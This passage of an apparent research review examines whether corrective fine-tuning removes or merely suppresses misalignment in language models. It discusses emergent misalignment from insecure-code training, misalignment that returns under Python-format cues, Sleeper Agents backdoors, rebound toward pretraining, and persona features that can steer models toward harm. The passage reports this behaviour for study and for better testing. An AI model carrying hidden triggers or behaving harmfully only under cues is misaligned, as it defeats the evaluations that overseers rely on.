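The model corrected with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses the harmful fine-tuning more fully, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread to other subjects. The two-weight model predicts the same difference between correcting with good code and correcting with good chat.

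Training on 140 examples reversed the harm caused by training on 6,000, but this does not prove that the original good behaviour survived the harmful training. Far fewer than 6,000 examples might have caused the same harm. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments on a different model, 295 examples of bad advice were enough. A stronger test would compare how quickly the model is corrected with how quickly a model that never had the good behaviour learns it.

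Researchers could also measure how quickly the harmful behaviour returns. If a corrected model becomes misaligned again after 50 examples of insecure code, while an untouched copy of GPT-4o needs several hundred, the correction removed only part of the earlier lesson.

### When cues bring the harm back

*Conditional misalignment* tested corrected models with cues from the harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, with and without a system prompt telling them to write their answers as Python strings. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the format was the only link to the insecure code.

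After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python format, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer in that format, so the difference is a small remaining effect of the first stage of training. Three trained models each answered every question 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and these came mostly from two of the eight questions. The researchers obtained consistent results with a different set of benign data and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1.

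They also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of context-dependent misalignment in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference optimisation. Ordinary alignment training can therefore also leave misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

### Correcting afterwards or mixing from the start

*Conditional misalignment* also mixed the insecure code and the chat examples into one dataset, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers.

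| Training | Plain questions | Python format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |

On plain questions, mixing in the chat data and training on it last both look successful. With the cue, the mixed models were misaligned more than fifty times as often as the model trained on the chat data last. GPT-4.1 did worse with mixing than GPT-4o. Its misalignment rate in the Python format was 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%.

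The ranking agrees with the two-weight model, but the corrected GPT-4o did much better than the two-weight model predicts. The chat examples contained no Python templates, yet training on them removed nearly all the misalignment in that format. The correction must have generalised from chat to code-like prompts, perhaps because nothing in the second stage reinforced the harmful behaviour on those prompts. In the mixed data, every pass over the insecure code reinforced that behaviour.

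This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the amounts of data may have differed and the second stage began with a fresh learning-rate schedule. But the gap is too large for a modest difference in the mix to explain. Among the mixed models, raising the proportion of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment in the Python format by less than three percentage points.

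Wang and colleagues also tried both approaches, this time with good and bad examples from the same domain. They first varied the proportion of harmful examples in a mixed dataset of 6,000. With code, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure, even though the other 1,500 were secure. With health advice, misalignment appeared when only 25% were wrong. In the corrective run, which trained on 6,000 insecure code examples first, about 140 secure ones afterward removed almost all of the misalignment. Those 140 were therefore more effective than 1,500 mixed in, at least on prompts without cues.

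At first sight these results contradict *Conditional misalignment*, in which mixtures with 90% insecure code looked safe on plain questions. The type of good data probably explains much of the difference. Chat examples give the model separate evidence about how to behave on ordinary prompts, whereas secure code appears on the same kind of prompt as insecure code. In the two-weight model, a mix of three harmful code examples for every good one leaves behaviour without code at −0.25, compared with −1 when the good examples are chat. (The two teams also used different graders, and Wang and colleagues' was stricter.)

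These comparisons favour correcting a model after it has trained on bad examples over mixing in good examples to dilute them. They give no reason to leave bad data in a training set if the developer can remove it beforehand. The developer should also test both kinds of model with cues, because a mixed model can pass ordinary tests while retaining far more of the harmful behaviour than a corrected one.

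A developer who wants a model to oppose congestion charges after an earlier run taught it to support them should put the opposing answers last. Mixing them in might leave the model's stance dependent on the style of the question. This is an inference from harmful behaviour, and a political stance may respond differently.

### What became of the sleeper agents

In 2024, the best-known evidence that later training only hides earlier behaviour was *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment in which the year in the prompt triggered a backdoor. It still shows that a hidden behaviour can survive correction, but a later replication on Llama models had mixed results, so nobody can infer from the original experiment how often this happens. It is also weak evidence about conflicting values, because the two behaviours were responses to different prompts.

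*Conditional misalignment* is more relevant to ordinary training because the model learned to treat the format of its insecure-code examples as a trigger, though nobody had planted one.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Further training can also bring back an earlier value without a special prompt. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that pretrained models resist alignment training and revert when they are later fine-tuned again.

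To measure resistance, researchers divided a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset into three parts and saved the model after training on each part. Each saved model then answered new prompts. The researchers moved later models back toward earlier ones by training them on the earlier models' answers. They also trained earlier models on the answers of later ones, which moved them forward. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back from the second model to the first and 0.202 going forward. The gaps on safety data were often much smaller. In one comparison with Llama2-13B, the loss was 0.2320 going back and 0.2327 going forward.

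This is close to a relearning test, since a model that goes back returns to an earlier state. However, the loss also depends on the answers. If the later model writes more varied answers, they will be harder for any model to predict, whatever its training history. Training a third model on both sets of answers would show how much of the gap comes from the answers.

A second experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower than those of the other models. The decline was steep at first and then levelled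 off.

The one-weight model explains the faster start but not the lower final scores. Each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so a weight that begins further from its target moves faster but never overtakes one that began closer. A simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain the lower scores either, because two models could return to the same point without one overtaking the other. More training on safe answers may give a model a clearer internal distinction between safe and unsafe, which negative examples can then reverse. The earlier training would then have a lasting effect by making the opposite behaviour easier to learn.

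Ji and colleagues also found that the initial decline was faster in larger models, comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also faster in models with more pretraining, which they tested using versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these patterns hold generally, researchers who test only small models will underestimate how easily later training undoes alignment in large ones.

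Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. If D_i is one of the datasets and ΔKL_i is the change in the divergence between the model and that dataset after a disturbance, the theory predicts that

|D_i| × ΔKL_i

is about the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance should move the model a thousand times further from its alignment data than from its pretraining data.

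The derivation leaves out the order of training because it assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. By itself, it therefore can't show whether training on A and then B ends differently from training on B and then A. It also depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed in the data, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the account as background for explaining why fine-tuning damages safety training.

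The idea of a pull towards pretraining still helps predict which values are likely to return. If a pretrained model already leans towards congestion charges, later training on unrelated material might restore some of its support. A model that had learned to support them only through fine-tuning would probably regain less. Ji and colleagues used negative examples that directly opposed the first round of training, so this prediction about unrelated material is an inference.

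### Traces of training order in the activations

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for traces of training order inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, for five epochs each. The datasets contained questions and answers about famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not identify the people from pretraining.

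The researchers then asked the finished model new questions about these strings and trained probes on its activations. A probe distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested it on people left out of the probe's training, so it hadn't simply memorised which string belonged to which stage. When they averaged the activations for each dataset, the six averages lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. Similar results appeared in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

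A dataset's average position on this line seems to reflect mainly how recently the model trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on one of the six datasets again, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end. Training longer on a dataset also moved its average in that direction. The trace didn't depend on obvious properties such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence, since most of the probes' accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for these.

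Next, they trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets shuffled together. Accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. In a variant with more natural names and sentences, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. For models trained on the shuffled data from the start, it was only 50%. So the shuffled training didn't fully remove the effect of the original order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

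None of these datasets contradicted each other, and the researchers leave conflicting data to future work. Conflicting data puts more pressure on the model to remove the earlier lesson, because answering the old way lowers its accuracy on the later examples. The trace also records roughly when the model learned about a person, which is different from a tendency to act on an earlier value. Even for facts, the trace was stronger for people than for individual questions. When both stages covered the same people but used different questions, probes identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and the shuffled training removed that signal completely.

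After fine-tuning on questions about which of two training stages a name came from, the model answered correctly for about 80% of names left out of that fine-tuning. A model could therefore, in principle, treat older and newer lessons differently, but it is unknown whether any model does so without such training.

### Features that turn a value on or off

Another way to look inside a model is to search for features, directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Wang and colleagues found such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active.

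The feature most closely tied to misalignment, which the researchers called the toxic persona, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. The researchers argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character and that harmful fine-tuning makes one of them more active.

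In mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was harmful, even though the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Mixing in good examples from the start had prevented the harmful answers but not all of the internal change.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly released models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Changing a single feature returned misaligned models almost to their original rate of harmful answers, without retraining. The same method produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models.

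The return to good behaviour suggests that harmful fine-tuning hadn't destroyed the earlier disposition, because steering along one direction would probably not be enough to rebuild it. Steering can also make a model harmful even if it never had harmful fine-tuning, so being able to steer a corrected model towards harm would not show that traces of the harmful training survived. The better test is to compare how active the feature is without steering in a corrected model and in one that never had the harmful training, on prompts with and without cues.

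### Replacement and suppression compared

Replacement is the simpler explanation for the reversal in Chen's runs. The model used the first convention no more often than a model that had never trained on it, and there was no sign that the convention could easily return. Replacement does not explain as easily why harmful behaviour reappears in a Python template, unless the replacement was incomplete. Suppression directly explains both that result and the quick recovery under steering.

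Suppression is hard to rule out as an explanation because, when a model shows no sign of its earlier value, someone can always say that the right cue hasn't been found. The claim is testable only when it predicts a difference from a model that never had the first training. The Python results show such a difference, although it is small. The fast correction in Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish one, because they didn't measure how quickly a model without the earlier good behaviour would learn it.

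Both explanations could be right for different prompts. Chen's two conventions used the same prompt format, so the model had no cue for when to keep using the first after it learned the second. Insecure code and friendly chat look very different, so a behaviour learned in one could survive there after training on the other. On this view, a later value replaces an earlier one where the two sets of training prompts overlap and may only suppress it elsewhere.

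A developer could test the overlap explanation by training two models on conflicting answers about congestion charges. For the first model, the supporting and opposing answers would share a single style. For the second, the supporting answers would come from policy reports and the opposing ones from online forums. Both models would train on the supporting answers first. If the explanation is right, questions in the style of a policy report should bring back support in the second model but not in the first. Each model would also need a comparison model trained only on the opposing answers, since a formal style might encourage support by itself.

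For the same reason, corrective examples should include prompts in the format of the original bad data as well as ordinary chat, and the tests should use formats that neither dataset contained. The developer should then fine-tune copies of the corrected model and the comparison model on a small amount of the original data, using the same low learning rate and saving both every few steps, to compare how quickly they relearn it. The developer needs to repeat this with several seeds, because a difference of ten steps could easily be noise.
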